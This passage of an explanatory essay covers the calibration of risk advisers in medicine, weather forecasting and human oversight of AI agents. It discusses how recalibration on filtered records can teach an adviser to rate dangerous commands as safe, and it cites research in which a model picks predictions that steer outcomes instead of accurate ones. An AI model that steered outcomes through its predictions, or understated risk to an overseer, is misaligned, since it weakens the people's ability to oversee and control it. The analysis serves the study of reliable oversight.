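Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove a theorem about calibration. It assumes that

- patients fall into two groups, and both treatment and outcome are yes/no,
- before deployment, doctors treated everyone or no one,
- after deployment, they treat only the group whose predicted probability is above a threshold,
- the share of patients in each group stays the same,
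- the model was calibrated on the records from before deployment.

Under these conditions, the model stays calibrated after deployment if and only if, for each group, either the treatment hasn't changed or the treatment has no effect on the outcome.

The proof is short. Take one group whose survival is p₁ with treatment and p₀ without it. Let π be 1 if doctors treated the group before deployment and 0 if they didn't, and let π′ be the same for afterwards. A calibrated model states the old survival rate. After deployment, survival differs from that number by

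(π′ − π)(p₁ − p₀).

This is zero only if one of the factors is zero. Assuming two groups gives each its own stated probability, so an error in one can't cancel an error in the other.

A model that is calibrated both before and after deployment can be useful for treatment decisions if treatment itself has drawbacks. The researchers conclude that such a model is useless, but their theorem covers only the predicted outcome, and patients can gain in other ways. Suppose a model leads doctors to stop giving a harsh treatment to patients whose survival it doesn't affect. Survival doesn't change and the model stays calibrated, but the patients avoid the side effects, which is a saving of C in the cost-loss model.

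The result about outcomes also holds under weaker assumptions than the theorem's. A calibrated model's average predicted probability equals the overall event rate, and that average stays the same if the mix of patients does, however many groups there are. A model that is calibrated before and after therefore can't have changed the total number of deaths, though with many groups it may have saved some patients at the expense of others who had the same predicted risk.

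### A harmful model that passes its check

A harmful model can't pass both checks in this setting, but it can easily pass the second one. Suppose the medical centre sees 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing tumours each year. Among patients with slow-growing tumours, 60% survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. Among those with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive that long with radiotherapy and 25% without it.

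At first the centre treats everyone, and a model trained on its records gives some patients a 60% chance of survival and others 40%. The centre then treats only patients with at least a 50% chance. After a year, evaluators notice that the model now overestimates survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and recalibrate it on the latest records.

| | Stated survival, slow / fast | Actual survival, slow / fast | ECE | Brier score | AUC | Survivors out of 200 |
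|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | 60% / 40% | 60% / 40% | 0 | 0.240 | 0.60 | 100 |
| First year of use | 60% / 40% | 60% / 25% | 0.075 | 0.225 | 0.68 | 85 |
| After recalibration | 60% / 25% | 60% / 25% | 0 | 0.214 | 0.68 | 85 |

The recalibrated model is perfectly calibrated and has a better Brier score and AUC than before deployment, but fifteen more patients a year die within six months. The Brier score improved even in the first year, while the model was miscalibrated, because a death rate of 75% is easier to predict than one of 60%.

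The first year's ECE of 0.075 was the only warning, and recalibration removed it. With a model from another hospital, even that warning might be missing. If the centre had bought a model from a hospital that never gave radiotherapy for fast-growing tumours, the model would have predicted 25% from the start. That prediction would have been wrong for the centre's patients until the centre acted on it, after which the model would have passed its first calibration check.

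Recalibration can also ruin a model that works. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis, so that doctors can give fluids and drugs in time. Suppose it correctly predicts a 30% risk without treatment for some patients, doctors treat everyone above 20%, and treatment lowers the risk to 10%. To evaluators, the predictions will appear 20 points too high. If they lower the predictions to 10%, doctors will stop treating these patients, and the risk will return to 30%.

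Someone overseeing AI agents could make the same mistake. If the overseer holds every command the AI adviser rates as high-risk, and a colleague makes it safe before it runs, the records will contain few harmful commands. The adviser will appear to overstate the risk, and recalibrating it on these records would train it to rate dangerous commands as safe.

### Predicting the outcome of each action

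One solution, called prediction under intervention, is for the model to predict the probability of the outcome under each available action. In the radiotherapy example, such a model would predict a survival rate of 60% with or without radiotherapy for slow-growing tumours, and 40% with it and 25% without it for fast-growing ones. If the centre thinks a gain of at least 5 percentage points justifies the side effects, it should treat only the fast-growing tumours, which is the reverse of what it did.

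These predictions don't go out of date merely because doctors change whom they treat, but they are hard to learn. Van Geloven and colleagues note that randomised trials provide the right data directly, though trials are usually small and exclude many kinds of patients. Researchers using ordinary records have to adjust for every reason why doctors treated some patients and not others, which they can't do if the records leave out an important one, as in the New Zealand model.

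Checking the calibration of these predictions is also harder, because each patient's outcome is observed only under the treatment they received. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) estimates the outcomes that weren't observed. If a patient started taking statins partway through a study, the method adjusts the patient's risk from that point on to estimate when a heart attack or stroke would have happened without the statins. Evaluators can then compare predicted and estimated outcomes in the usual way. The check relies on an assumed effect of statins, and if the assumed effect is too large, a model that overstates the untreated risk can look calibrated.

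The records may also come to lack the cases that matter. Once the medical centre stops treating fast-growing tumours, its new records include no treated patients in that group, and no statistical adjustment of those records alone can recover the 40%. An overseer who blocks every command of a certain kind has the opposite gap, with no record of what happens without intervention.

Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, dispute an article's conclusion that any non-causal model may be futile or harmful. They call this overstated and misleading, since a prediction model is meant to estimate a person's risk, not the effect of changing something. Balcarcel and colleagues agree that a model used only to estimate risk may not need causal methods.

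Ordinary risk is also a reasonable guide to treatment when the patients at highest risk benefit most. Van Amsterdam and colleagues expect this of cholesterol-lowering drugs. If a drug prevents a quarter of heart attacks in every group, it lowers a 20% risk by 5 percentage points and a 4% risk by 1. Ranking patients by risk then puts those who benefit most first. The radiotherapy model fails because the centre treated patients with the best prognosis on the unchecked assumption that they had the most to gain.

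A model that accounts for how its predictions affect outcomes could still use that information badly. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) tests models that take their own prediction into account, using a breast cancer dataset and a simple simulation of how predictions change outcomes. Taking the prediction into account could greatly improve accuracy. The researchers could also make the same model choose predictions that promote a particular outcome, rather than accurate ones, by changing only the rule for choosing a prediction.

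The two goals conflict in the radiotherapy example. Suppose the model must predict either survival or death, and doctors treat only patients predicted to survive. If it predicts death for patients with fast-growing tumours, they go untreated and the prediction is right 75% of the time. If it predicts survival, they receive radiotherapy and the prediction is right only 40% of the time. Predicting death is therefore more accurate, but 75% of these patients die, compared with 60% when the model predicts survival.

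### Testing the policy and watching the patients

Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster-randomised trial the best test of whether a model is safe to use. Researchers give the model to randomly chosen caregivers or hospitals, then compare their patients' outcomes with those of patients treated without it. In the radiotherapy example, such a trial would compare 85 survivors out of 200 with 100 out of 200. The trial measures the overall effect of giving doctors the model, including when they ignore or misunderstand it, and the comparison is valid even if the model's probabilities are wrong.

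Balcarcel and colleagues write that trials are expensive and sometimes unethical, and can take years, by which time the patients, the treatments or the model may have changed. They add that results from one hospital may not apply to another. Trials would be even harder for AI developers who release a new model every few months, because a trial of one version may provide little evidence about the next.

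Hospitals can monitor outcomes with fewer resources. If they tracked six-month survival by tumour type, they would see it fall from 40% to 25% among patients with fast-growing tumours. With 100 such patients each year, this fall is a little over twice its standard error, so one year of data would be suggestive but not conclusive. Among all 200 patients, survival falls only from 50% to 42.5%, about one and a half standard errors, which is why van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest choosing important subgroups in advance. They also warn that comparisons over time can mislead if other policies changed or survival was already rising or falling.

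They propose monitoring changes in treatment as well. Balcarcel and colleagues similarly recommend recording how often doctors follow a model's advice. If a sepsis model seems to overstate risk and doctors nearly always acted on its warnings, treatment may have prevented the cases it predicted. If doctors mostly ignored the warnings, it is more likely that the model did overstate the risk.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues found that guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration seems to focus mostly on predictive performance after deployment, and that the European Medicines Agency's paper on AI recommends monitoring only predictive performance. TRIPOD+AI, a widely used reporting guideline for medical prediction models, doesn't require developers to report how a model's predictions and the treatments that follow might affect its later performance.

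## A card game with a perfectly calibrated adviser

The guarantee that comes with calibrated advice holds only when the overseer bases the decision on the adviser's number alone. Overseers usually know something else. A doctor has talked to the patient, and an employee may know what a database is used for. In 2023 Nina Corvelo Benz and Manuel Gomez Rodriguez, computer scientists at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, argued that this private information can keep an overseer from deciding optimally even when the adviser is perfectly calibrated.

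Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez describe an overseer who forms an opinion before seeing the advice. They call this overseer rational, meaning that a higher probability from the adviser or a stronger initial suspicion never makes the overseer less likely to act.

An invented example shows the difficulty. As before, pausing a command has a loss of 1 and letting a harmful command run unchecked has a loss of 20, so the overseer should pause a command when its risk of harm is above 5%. The adviser reads the text of each command, and the overseer knows which system it will run on. Each of them estimates the risk at 4.5% for half of the commands and 5.5% for the other half. All four combinations of their estimates are equally common, and the table gives the true risk for each.

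| | Overseer's own estimate is 4.5% | Overseer's own estimate is 5.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser states 4.5% | 0% | 9% |
| Adviser states 5.5% | 9% | 2% |

The adviser is perfectly calibrated, because 0% and 9% average 4.5%, and 9% and 2% average 5.5%. The overseer's own estimates are calibrated too. Perhaps the risk in the last cell is only 2% because engineers rehearse drastic commands before running them on important systems, a practice neither estimate takes into account.

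The best policy is to pause a command only when the two estimates differ, which gives an average loss of 0.60. The overseer described above can't follow it, because if they pause commands with one high estimate, they must also pause those with two. The best this overseer can do is pause everything except the commands with two low estimates, for an average loss of 0.75. Following either estimate alone gives 0.95, and ignoring both gives 1.00.

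An overseer who knew the four risks would have good reason to pause only when the estimates differ, so it is generous to call an overseer who can't do this "rational". But most overseers don't know these risks and can't work them out from the track records of the two estimates. The same calibrated estimates would also fit risks of 4%, 5%, 5% and 6%, or 9%, 0%, 0% and 11%, so when both estimates are 5.5%, the true risk could be 2%, 6% or 11%.

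The same gap in knowledge makes it hard to combine predictions automatically. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) considers fixed rules for turning several calibrated predictions into one yes/no answer. According to the summary by Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026), every non-trivial rule will sometimes do worse than the worse of two predictors. Nalisnick and colleagues also studied systems that decide whether a person or a model should handle each case. Such a system has to know which cases each handles better, which may be impossible if the person relies on information the system can't observe.

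### Human-alignment

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez proposed a further condition on the adviser, which they call human-alignment. It concerns only how two sets of estimates fit together, and has nothing to do with whether an AI system has good goals. Write r(a, h) for the frequency of the event when the adviser states a and the overseer's own confidence is h. The adviser is perfectly aligned with the overseer if

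r(a, h) ≤ r(a′, h′) whenever a ≤ a′ and h ≤ h′.

In other words, the event never becomes less likely when one kind of confidence rises and the other rises or stays the same. The maximum alignment error is the largest violation of this condition, the highest value of r(a, h) − r(a′, h′) over all such pairs. In the example, it is 0.07, because the risk falls from 9% to 2% when one estimate rises and the other stays at 5.5%.

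If alignment is perfect, the best policy is one that a "rational" overseer can follow. Otherwise, the loss from following the best such policy instead of the best policy overall is at most a multiple of the maximum alignment error, and the multiple depends on the stakes. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) gives a version of this bound in which the multiple is 49 for the overseer in the example. The bound is then 3.4 per case, too large to be useful to an overseer who loses only 0.95 by relying on their own estimate without any advice. The actual loss from following the best "rational" policy is 0.15.

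Alignment depends on how the adviser's numbers rank cases, so an adviser could double every probability and stay aligned. An adviser who always states the base rate is also aligned if the event becomes more frequent as the overseer's own confidence rises. So alignment, like calibration, is not evidence of knowledge.

The maximum alignment error also doesn't depend on the overseer's threshold. If the risk falls from 60% to 40% as both kinds of confidence rise, the error is 0.20, but an overseer with a 5% threshold should act in both cases. If the risk falls from 7% to 3%, the error is only 0.04, but the same overseer should act at 7% and not at 3%.

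### Calibrating separately for each level of confidence

One way to achieve alignment is multicalibration, or calibration within each of many subgroups of cases as well as overall. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced the idea to protect against discrimination, since a model can be calibrated overall while overstating the risk for one group of people and understating it for another. The paper proves that an efficient method can achieve multicalibration for any collection of sufficiently large groups.

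For an overseer with private information, each relevant group consists of the cases in which the overseer had the same confidence before seeing the advice. In the example, a multicalibrated adviser would need to know the overseer's estimate. It would state 0% or 9% if that estimate was 4.5%, and 9% or 2% if it was 5.5%. The overseer could then compare the stated number directly with the 5% threshold and achieve the best possible loss of 0.60. The number would already account for the overseer's private information, to the extent that their confidence reflected it.

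### Three ways of showing the same cards

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making*, tested whether alignment matters in practice by recruiting 703 people to play an online card game. In each of 24 rounds, the game picked a random card from a pile of 65 red and black cards. The player saw 21 cards from the pile, stated how confident they were that the picked card was red, and guessed its colour. The game then showed an AI's probability that the card was red and let the player revise both answers. Players won a point for a correct final guess and lost one for a wrong one, and each point was worth £0.12.

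The AI was calibrated by construction. For each of the twelve probabilities it could state, there were two types of pile, one with a higher share of red cards than stated and one with a share lower by the same amount. Every player saw both types, so the stated probability was right on average.

The researchers varied alignment by changing which 21 cards the players saw. One group saw a random selection. For the other groups, the game made each card of one colour four times as likely to appear as each card of the other. This either exaggerated the difference between the pile and the AI's number or reversed it. Suppose the AI states 62%, which corresponds to 40 red cards, and the two piles have 45 and 35. The players would see roughly these numbers of red cards:

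| Selection of cards | Pile with 45 red cards | Pile with 35 red cards |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 14 or 15 of 21 | 11 of 21 |
| Difference exaggerated | 18 or 19 of 21 | 6 of 21 |
| Difference reversed | 9 of 21 | 16 or 17 of 21 |

In the last row, the player sees more red cards when the pile contains fewer of them. So among rounds with the same AI number, red is less likely when the player feels more confident of it, which is a failure of alignment.

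A fourth group saw cards chosen in the same way as in the last row, but with a repaired AI. To repair it, the researchers used rounds played by 302 of the 703 participants. They sorted these rounds into four levels by the player's initial confidence in red, from very low to very high. Within each level, they ordered the rounds by the AI's probability and divided them into five bins of equal size. In each new round, the game found the bin that matched the player's confidence and the AI's original probability, then replaced that probability with the average share of red cards in the bin.

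The table gives the measured alignment errors, along with the ECE values that Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez report in the preprint of the same study.

| Group | Maximum alignment error | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.06 | 0.055 |
| Exaggerated | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| Reversed | 0.20 | 0.036 |
| Reversed, repaired AI | 0.12 | 0.033 |

The first three groups had the same AI and the same types of pile, so the differences in their ECE are probably due to chance. But an evaluator who compared those groups on ECE would have preferred the one with the worst alignment.

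### What happened to the guesses

The best guess in each round was the colour of most of the cards in the pile. After a bad first guess, players in the two better-aligned groups switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than players in the reversed group. According to the statistical analysis, the odds that this difference was real were more than 100 to 1. After a good first guess, the better-aligned groups did one or two points worse.

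On average, players behaved like the overseer in the theory. They were more likely to guess red when either the AI's number or their own initial confidence in red was higher. However, the theory doesn't explain the 15 points. It concerns the best result such players could achieve, and the preprint reports that this best result barely differed between the groups. The groups differed more in how close players came to it.

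One reason may be that the groups saw different kinds of misleading cards. Suppose the AI states 46% for a pile with 35 red cards out of 65, so it favours black although most cards are red. In the reversed group, about 6 of the 21 cards shown would be red, so the player would guess black and the AI's number would support the mistake. In the exaggerated group, 16 or 17 would be red, so the player would probably guess correctly and the AI would contradict them. The AI therefore had less chance to correct bad first guesses in the reversed group and more chance to turn players away from correct ones in the exaggerated group, which matches the direction of both results.

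The researchers knew that the groups had different numbers of misleading rounds, so they compared players separately after good and bad first guesses. This doesn't account for differences in the kind of misleading round. They found that, in the rounds where the AI helped or misled players, it disagreed more with their first guesses in the better-aligned groups. The random group also had an easier task, since the best guess from the cards alone would have been right about 74% of the time, compared with about 69% in the other groups.

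The repaired AI gives a cleaner comparison because its players saw the same piles and cards as the reversed group. They chose the best final guess about 2 percentage points more often than that group, whether their first guess had been good or bad. The evidence for this improvement was strong after good first guesses, but the odds in its favor were only 2.6 to 1 after bad ones. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a calibrated adviser's usefulness can depend on what its user already knows, but the measured benefit of correcting the adviser's numbers was small.

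The repair was incomplete, which may have limited the benefit. The maximum alignment error fell only from 0.20 to 0.12, and the AI could state just five different numbers, instead of twelve, at each level of the player's confidence. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a larger effect with finer bins or more data.

### Repairing an adviser for rare harms

The game penalised both mistakes equally, so the threshold was 50%, and when the probability is near that threshold, a card's colour is close to a coin toss. Losing a point on a card is also very different from letting through a harmful command. An overseer with a 5% threshold needs accurate probabilities in a much narrower range, and harms are too rare for the overseer to get them quickly.

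After exclusions, the repair used about 6,200 rounds from 260 players, an average of roughly 300 rounds in each of twenty bins. If an overseer had 300 past commands in a bin and 4% of them were harmful, the estimated risk would have a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, which is hardly precise enough to tell whether the true risk is below 5%. The researchers had an easier job because they averaged the actual share of red cards in each pile, while an overseer would know only whether each command had caused harm.

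A repair based on the overseer's confidence also depends on a given level of confidence continuing to mean the same thing. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) cites evidence that working with an AI persistently shifts people's confidence towards the AI's average confidence. It also reports an experiment in which 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed cancer. Some of them practised with an AI whose probabilities were more cautious than its accuracy warranted. They later gave extreme probabilities less often, even when working without the AI.

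For those novices, the change was an improvement. But if an overseer who used to say "90%" now says "75%" about the same kind of case, a correction based on the old answers will put the case in the wrong group, so the adviser would need recalibrating as the overseer changed. Even a correct number helps only if the overseer interprets it correctly, which people often fail to do.

### Learning when to rely on an aligned adviser

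Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez published a different argument for alignment in May 2026. They asked how quickly an overseer could learn the best policy from experience. Suppose the overseer distinguishes H levels of their own confidence and the adviser can state B probabilities. Without further assumptions, the overseer has to learn what to do in each of the H × B combinations. Any learning method will, in some situation, have a total avoidable loss over T cases of at least order √(HBT).

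With perfect alignment, the overseer needs only one cutoff on the adviser's number for each level of their own confidence. The more worried they already are, the lower the cutoff. Corvelo Benz and colleagues describe a simple method for finding these cutoffs. For each level of confidence, the learner works out how well every possible cutoff would have done in past cases and uses the best one. Each outcome provides information about all the cutoffs at once, so the loss no longer depends on B and is at most of order √(HT log T).

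Because of the logarithm, the improvement is small for an adviser that states only a few probabilities. For T = 2,000, log T is 7.6, so replacing a B of 12 with log T reduces the loss by only about a fifth, ignoring constants. The improvement is much larger for an adviser that can state any whole percentage.

This way of using advice doesn't require calibration. Like the weather users who searched for their best cutoff, the learner can use misleading labels as long as higher labels go with higher risk. Multicalibration would make the search unnecessary, because the best cutoff would then always equal the cost-loss ratio.

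The researchers tested the method on data from the four card-game groups and from four earlier tasks, in which people judged paintings, sarcasm, photographs of cities and census records. The method had less avoidable loss than a learner that treated every combination separately, except in the census task, where the maximum alignment error was 0.67. It succeeded even in the reversed card game, because it works as long as the risk rises with the adviser's number at each level of the player's confidence. Reversing the cards mainly disrupted the relationship between the player's confidence and the risk.

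These tests used an algorithm with perfect records as the learner, so they don't show how quickly a person would find the cutoffs. The proof also assumes that the learner sees the outcome whatever it decides. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give the example of doctors who start antibiotics before the laboratory results arrive and still get the results. But a bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the customer would have repaid it. An overseer who blocks a command often doesn't find out what it would have done either, and the researchers leave open how much alignment would help in such cases.

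## How people read the probabilities they are shown

Calibration protects overseers who follow the cost-loss rule, but it can't protect those who dismiss a 16% risk as too small to act on. Psychologists have used simulated weather decisions to test how closely people follow the rule. Some computer scientists have also changed the displayed numbers to suit how people read them.

### Salting the roads

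Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, reported that people decide better when a forecast includes its uncertainty. LeClerc's doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), describes three such experiments. Students at the University of Washington played the manager of a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. On each of 120 simulated nights, they saw a forecast of the lowest temperature and decided whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000, and not salting cost $6,000 if the temperature fell to freezing. C/L was 1/6, so they should have salted whenever the chance of freezing was 17% or more.

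The first experiment had 284 participants after exclusions, in four groups. One group saw only the temperature forecast. A second also saw the chance of freezing as a percentage, and a third saw it as a frequency, such as "20 out of 100 days like this". The fourth saw the temperature forecast and a computer's recommendation, which followed the 17% rule. The probabilities were calibrated. The temperature forecasts had an average error of 3.3°F for half of the nights and twice that for the other half.

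The table gives the average expected cost per night for participants who saw the more accurate forecasts first. LeClerc calculated the costs from the chance of freezing, so luck doesn't affect them.

| | More accurate forecasts | Less accurate forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible decisions | $924 | $1,000 |
| Salting every night | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Temperature and frequency | $1,013 | $1,320 |
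| Temperature and percentage | $1,015 | $1,355 |
| Temperature and recommendation | $1,051 | $1,459 |
| Temperature only | $1,064 | $1,521 |

The two groups that saw probabilities did best, and their decisions suffered less when the forecasts became less accurate. However, every group in this experiment and the other two did worse than someone who ignored the forecasts and salted every night would have done. A user who follows the cost-loss rule can't do worse with calibrated probabilities than with the base rate, so many of these participants must have been acting at the wrong probabilities or inconsistently.

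The benefit of seeing probabilities also depended on the order of the nights. Among participants who began with the less accurate forecasts, those who saw probabilities did no better than those who didn't, even after the forecasts improved. They also trusted the more accurate forecasts less than participants who had started with them (an average rating of 2.4 out of 5, compared with 2.9). The probabilities were well calibrated throughout, so an adviser can apparently lose people's trust just by being uncertain at the start.

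Close to the threshold, seeing a low percentage made participants less likely to salt the roads, whether or not they should have. When the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, participants who saw percentages wrongly left the roads unsalted 65% of the time, compared with 51% for those who saw only the temperature. When the chance was between 10% and 16%, participants who saw percentages salted needlessly 10% of the time, compared with 30% for the temperature-only group.

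These mistakes were fairly cheap. With a 20% chance of freezing, leaving the roads unsalted has an expected cost of $1,200, only $200 more than salting, whereas with a 45% chance the difference is $1,700. The participants who saw probabilities did better overall because they salted more often on the nights when not salting had the highest expected cost.

LeClerc also asked participants how they had decided. Only two of the 155 who saw probabilities described anything like comparing the cost of salting with the penalty. Twenty of those who saw percentages named a percentage at which they started salting. The average was 31%, which would have been the right threshold for a penalty of about $3,300.

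LeClerc's payment rule may account for some of the reluctance to salt. Salting every night left a participant with $24,000 of virtual money, and participants earned $1 in cash for each $1,000 above that amount. Salting every night therefore earned nothing, and finishing with less than $24,000 carried no further penalty, so participants had a reason to gamble on not salting. The rule was the same for all the groups, so it doesn't undermine the comparison between them.

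The overseer in the earlier examples should pause commands at 5% and would do worse by habitually waiting for 31%. Adviser B, which is perfectly calibrated, gives its high-risk cases 16%, so an overseer who waited for 31% would pause none of them and lose 0.80 per case, the same as without advice. Adviser D gives the same cases 60%, so this overseer would pause them all and lose only 0.36. The basic argument for shifting the numbers is that someone who misreads probabilities in this way is better off with an adviser that greatly overstates risk than with a calibrated one.

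### Adjusting for prospect theory

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979, holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and feel losses about twice as strongly as gains of the same size. It also holds that people choose between gambles as if small probabilities were larger than they are and large probabilities smaller.

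Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2026), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, tried to cancel the second effect by displaying different numbers. If people treat 90% as though it were 80%, for example, the system should display an 80% chance as 90%. They used the standard formula for how much weight people give to a probability p,

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

where γ is between 0 and 1 and a lower value means more distortion. The corrected display applies the inverse of this function to the calibrated probability.

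The researchers tested five displays on tasks about rain forecasts and loan approvals, and each participant saw only one display. Four groups saw either the raw output of a neural network or its calibrated output, each with or without the prospect theory correction. The fifth group saw the same numbers as the group with calibrated and corrected probabilities, but the outcomes were random.

Calibration alone made almost no difference to how closely people's actions followed the probabilities. Their actions followed the probabilities more closely when the display had both calibration and the correction than with either display that lacked the correction. Neither calibration nor the correction significantly changed how much people said they trusted the system.

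Nizri and colleagues measured the correlation between probabilities and actions, not the quality of decisions. An overseer who acts a little more readily as the stated risk rises could have a high correlation and still let through every command with a 16% risk. The correction also spreads the displayed numbers further apart, which can raise the correlation even if people respond to each number as before. The group with random outcomes doesn't rule this out, because its members could have learned that the numbers were useless and stopped following them.

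For rare harms, the correction may be in the wrong direction. It displays small probabilities as even smaller, on the assumption that people overreact to them. But the participants in the salting experiments reacted too little to probabilities around 20%. LeClerc points out that the overweighting in prospect theory usually appears when people make a single choice from a description. People who repeatedly experience rare events tend to underestimate them, because most of the time nothing happens. Someone who reviews an AI agent's commands every day is more like the second group.

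### Displays designed to be overconfident

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) had earlier learned the adjustment from people's behaviour rather than from a theory, in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*. Participants answered two-choice questions about paintings, city photographs, sarcasm and census records. They marked their answer and confidence on a single scale, saw the AI's advice on the same scale, and could then change their response. The "AI" advice was the average answer of an earlier group of people, and it was roughly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.074.

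Participants changed their responses only about half the time. The researchers trained one small neural network to predict when people would respond to the advice and another to predict how far they would shift their answers. They then used both networks to search for the display that should give the most accurate final answers. The display could change the advice's stated confidence but not which answer it favoured. It converted the probability to log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), multiplied the distance from 50% by one number and added another. The best version made the advice look much more confident than it was.

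The prediction held in a test with new participants in Britain. The overconfident display raised the accuracy of final answers by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 points for cities, compared with the original display. The average gain was 5.2 points.

The advice was right about 90% of the time on these two tasks, while people working alone were right 64% of the time for paintings and 71% for cities, so anything that made participants follow the advice more often was likely to help them. The experiment shows that people underused good advice and a more confident display could partly correct this. It gives little reason to expect the same benefit when the adviser is no better than the overseer.

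The two mistakes in these tasks were equally serious, as in the card game. For an overseer guarding against rare harms, a display that moves every number away from 50% makes small risks look smaller. The next table illustrates this, using γ = 0.7 for the prospect theory correction and an overconfident display that adds 1 to each number's distance from 50% in log-odds.

| True risk | Display with prospect theory correction | Overconfident display |
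|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| 10% | 4.4% | 3.9% |
| 20% | 13% | 8.4% |

An overseer with a 5% threshold who believed either display would allow a command with a 10% risk. A road manager with the 17% threshold would likewise leave the roads unsalted when the chance of freezing was 20%. Vodrahalli and colleagues suggest that where mistakes have very serious consequences, a designer could fit the display to those consequences instead. They acknowledge that their altered advice can mislead users and say their methods aren't yet suitable for practical use.

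### A cautious AI as a teacher

The opposite adjustment can also have a benefit. The preregistered white blood cell experiment in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, published in November 2026, tested whether seeing an AI's probabilities could teach people to state better ones of their own. The 300 novices estimated the probability that a cell was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They first judged 100 cells, learning the right answer after each one, and then another 100, seeing an AI's prediction after each. In the final test they saw neither the answers nor the AI's predictions.

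The AI was right about 94% of the time, and the researchers displayed its predictions in three ways, each to 100 people:

- The original probabilities were too cautious for such an accurate AI, because it had learned from averaged human judgments.
- The recalibrated probabilities were much more accurate as statements of the AI's own uncertainty, and were at most 10% or at least 90% for over 80% of the cells.
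- The categorical display gave only "blast" or "non-blast".

The researchers measured calibration error with the squared term from Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score. All three groups started at around 0.065. Among people who had seen the cautious probabilities, the error fell by 0.020, to 0.041, which means the typical gap between stated and actual frequencies fell from about 25 percentage points to about 20. The error hardly changed in the other two groups.

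According to the researchers' fitted model, when a typical participant in this group was 90% sure, they were right only about 65% of the time at the start and about 77% of the time after practising with the cautious AI. But they had not learned which cells were harder to judge. Their accuracy rose by about 4 percentage points, similar to the other groups, and the researchers found no clear advantage in how well their probabilities separated blasts from other cells. They seem to have learned to be less certain in general, which made their probabilities safer to take at face value but not much more informative.

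The final test measured unaided judgment, so it doesn't establish that people make better decisions while a cautious AI is advising them, and they might make worse ones. If the AI is 95% sure that a cell is a blast but displays 70%, a doctor may dismiss a warning that deserved attention. The researchers cite the finding by Vodrahalli and colleagues that people can decide more accurately when shown more extreme probabilities, and note that the best display for a decision may be the opposite of the best one for teaching. The participants were novices tested in the same session, so nobody knows how long the improvement lasts or whether experts would show it.

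The experiment gives an organisation a reason to use different displays for training and for live decisions, but not to hide the difference. The researchers say that the accurate probability should remain available and that the purpose of any altered version should be made explicit.

### The Weather Channel's 20%

The Weather Channel, an American broadcaster and website, overstated the chance of rain to the public for years. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, compared 169,163 of its forecasts with the weather at 42 places in the United States between November 2004 and January 2006. When the same-day forecast gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained only 5.5% of the time. Most same-day forecasts of 40% or more were well calibrated.

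Bickel and Kim suspected the software that forecasters used to edit the computer's predictions. Forecasters changed a description, such as "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and a program adjusted the underlying probabilities to match. The program counted any chance of rain up to 29% as dry, and seemed to treat probabilities in that range as nearly equivalent.

The statistician Nate Silver gave a different explanation in 2012. In a passage from his book quoted by Econlib, he writes that the shift was deliberate and that the Weather Channel was willing to admit it. He reasons that people are angry when unexpected rain ruins a picnic but treat unexpected sunshine as a bonus. *The weatherman is not a moron* (Curry, 2012) quotes a magazine article in which Silver makes the same argument. Bruce Rose, a former vice president of the company, told Silver that if its rain forecasts had no bias,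 "we'd probably be in trouble". Rose had also explained the forecasting process to Bickel and Kim, who don't call the shift deliberate. Both explanations could be true, since a company has little reason to fix software whose errors please its audience.

Whatever the cause, the shift misled anyone whose threshold for taking a precaution was between 5.5% and 20%. Suppose a precaution costs 10% of the loss from rain. On a "20%" day, someone who trusts the forecast spends that 10% to avoid an expected loss of only 5.5%. The Weather Channel gave this forecast on more than a quarter of the days in the sample. People with thresholds below 5.5% or above 20% would have made the same decision with an accurate forecast, so the shift didn't help them.

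Picnickers who hate being caught in the rain don't need an exaggerated forecast either, if they follow the cost-loss rule. Their dislike of rain gives them a low threshold for canceling, so they can cancel at an unexaggerated forecast of 5%. A forecaster who raises the number for them counts that dislike twice, once in the forecast and once in their threshold.

The error could be large even though the forecasts contained useful information. The same-day forecasts had a Brier skill score of 36%, and Bickel and Kim credit the human forecasters with considerably improving the computer's predictions, despite introducing bias at the low end. Someone who knew the researchers' results could have used the forecasts well by reading "20%" as 5.5%.

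However, the right correction wasn't the same for every forecast. Same-day probabilities were on average 8.6 percentage points too high from April to September, but only 2.9 points too high in the rest of the year. The errors also varied with how far ahead the forecast was. *TWC Southeast* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) pooled later forecasts for the southeastern states, made different numbers of days ahead from 2008 to 2010. In that pool, rain followed a "20%" forecast about 17% of the time. That is much closer to calibration, but the figure covers one region and many lead times, so it doesn't establish that the same-day forecasts had improved.

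### When readers differ, and when they learn

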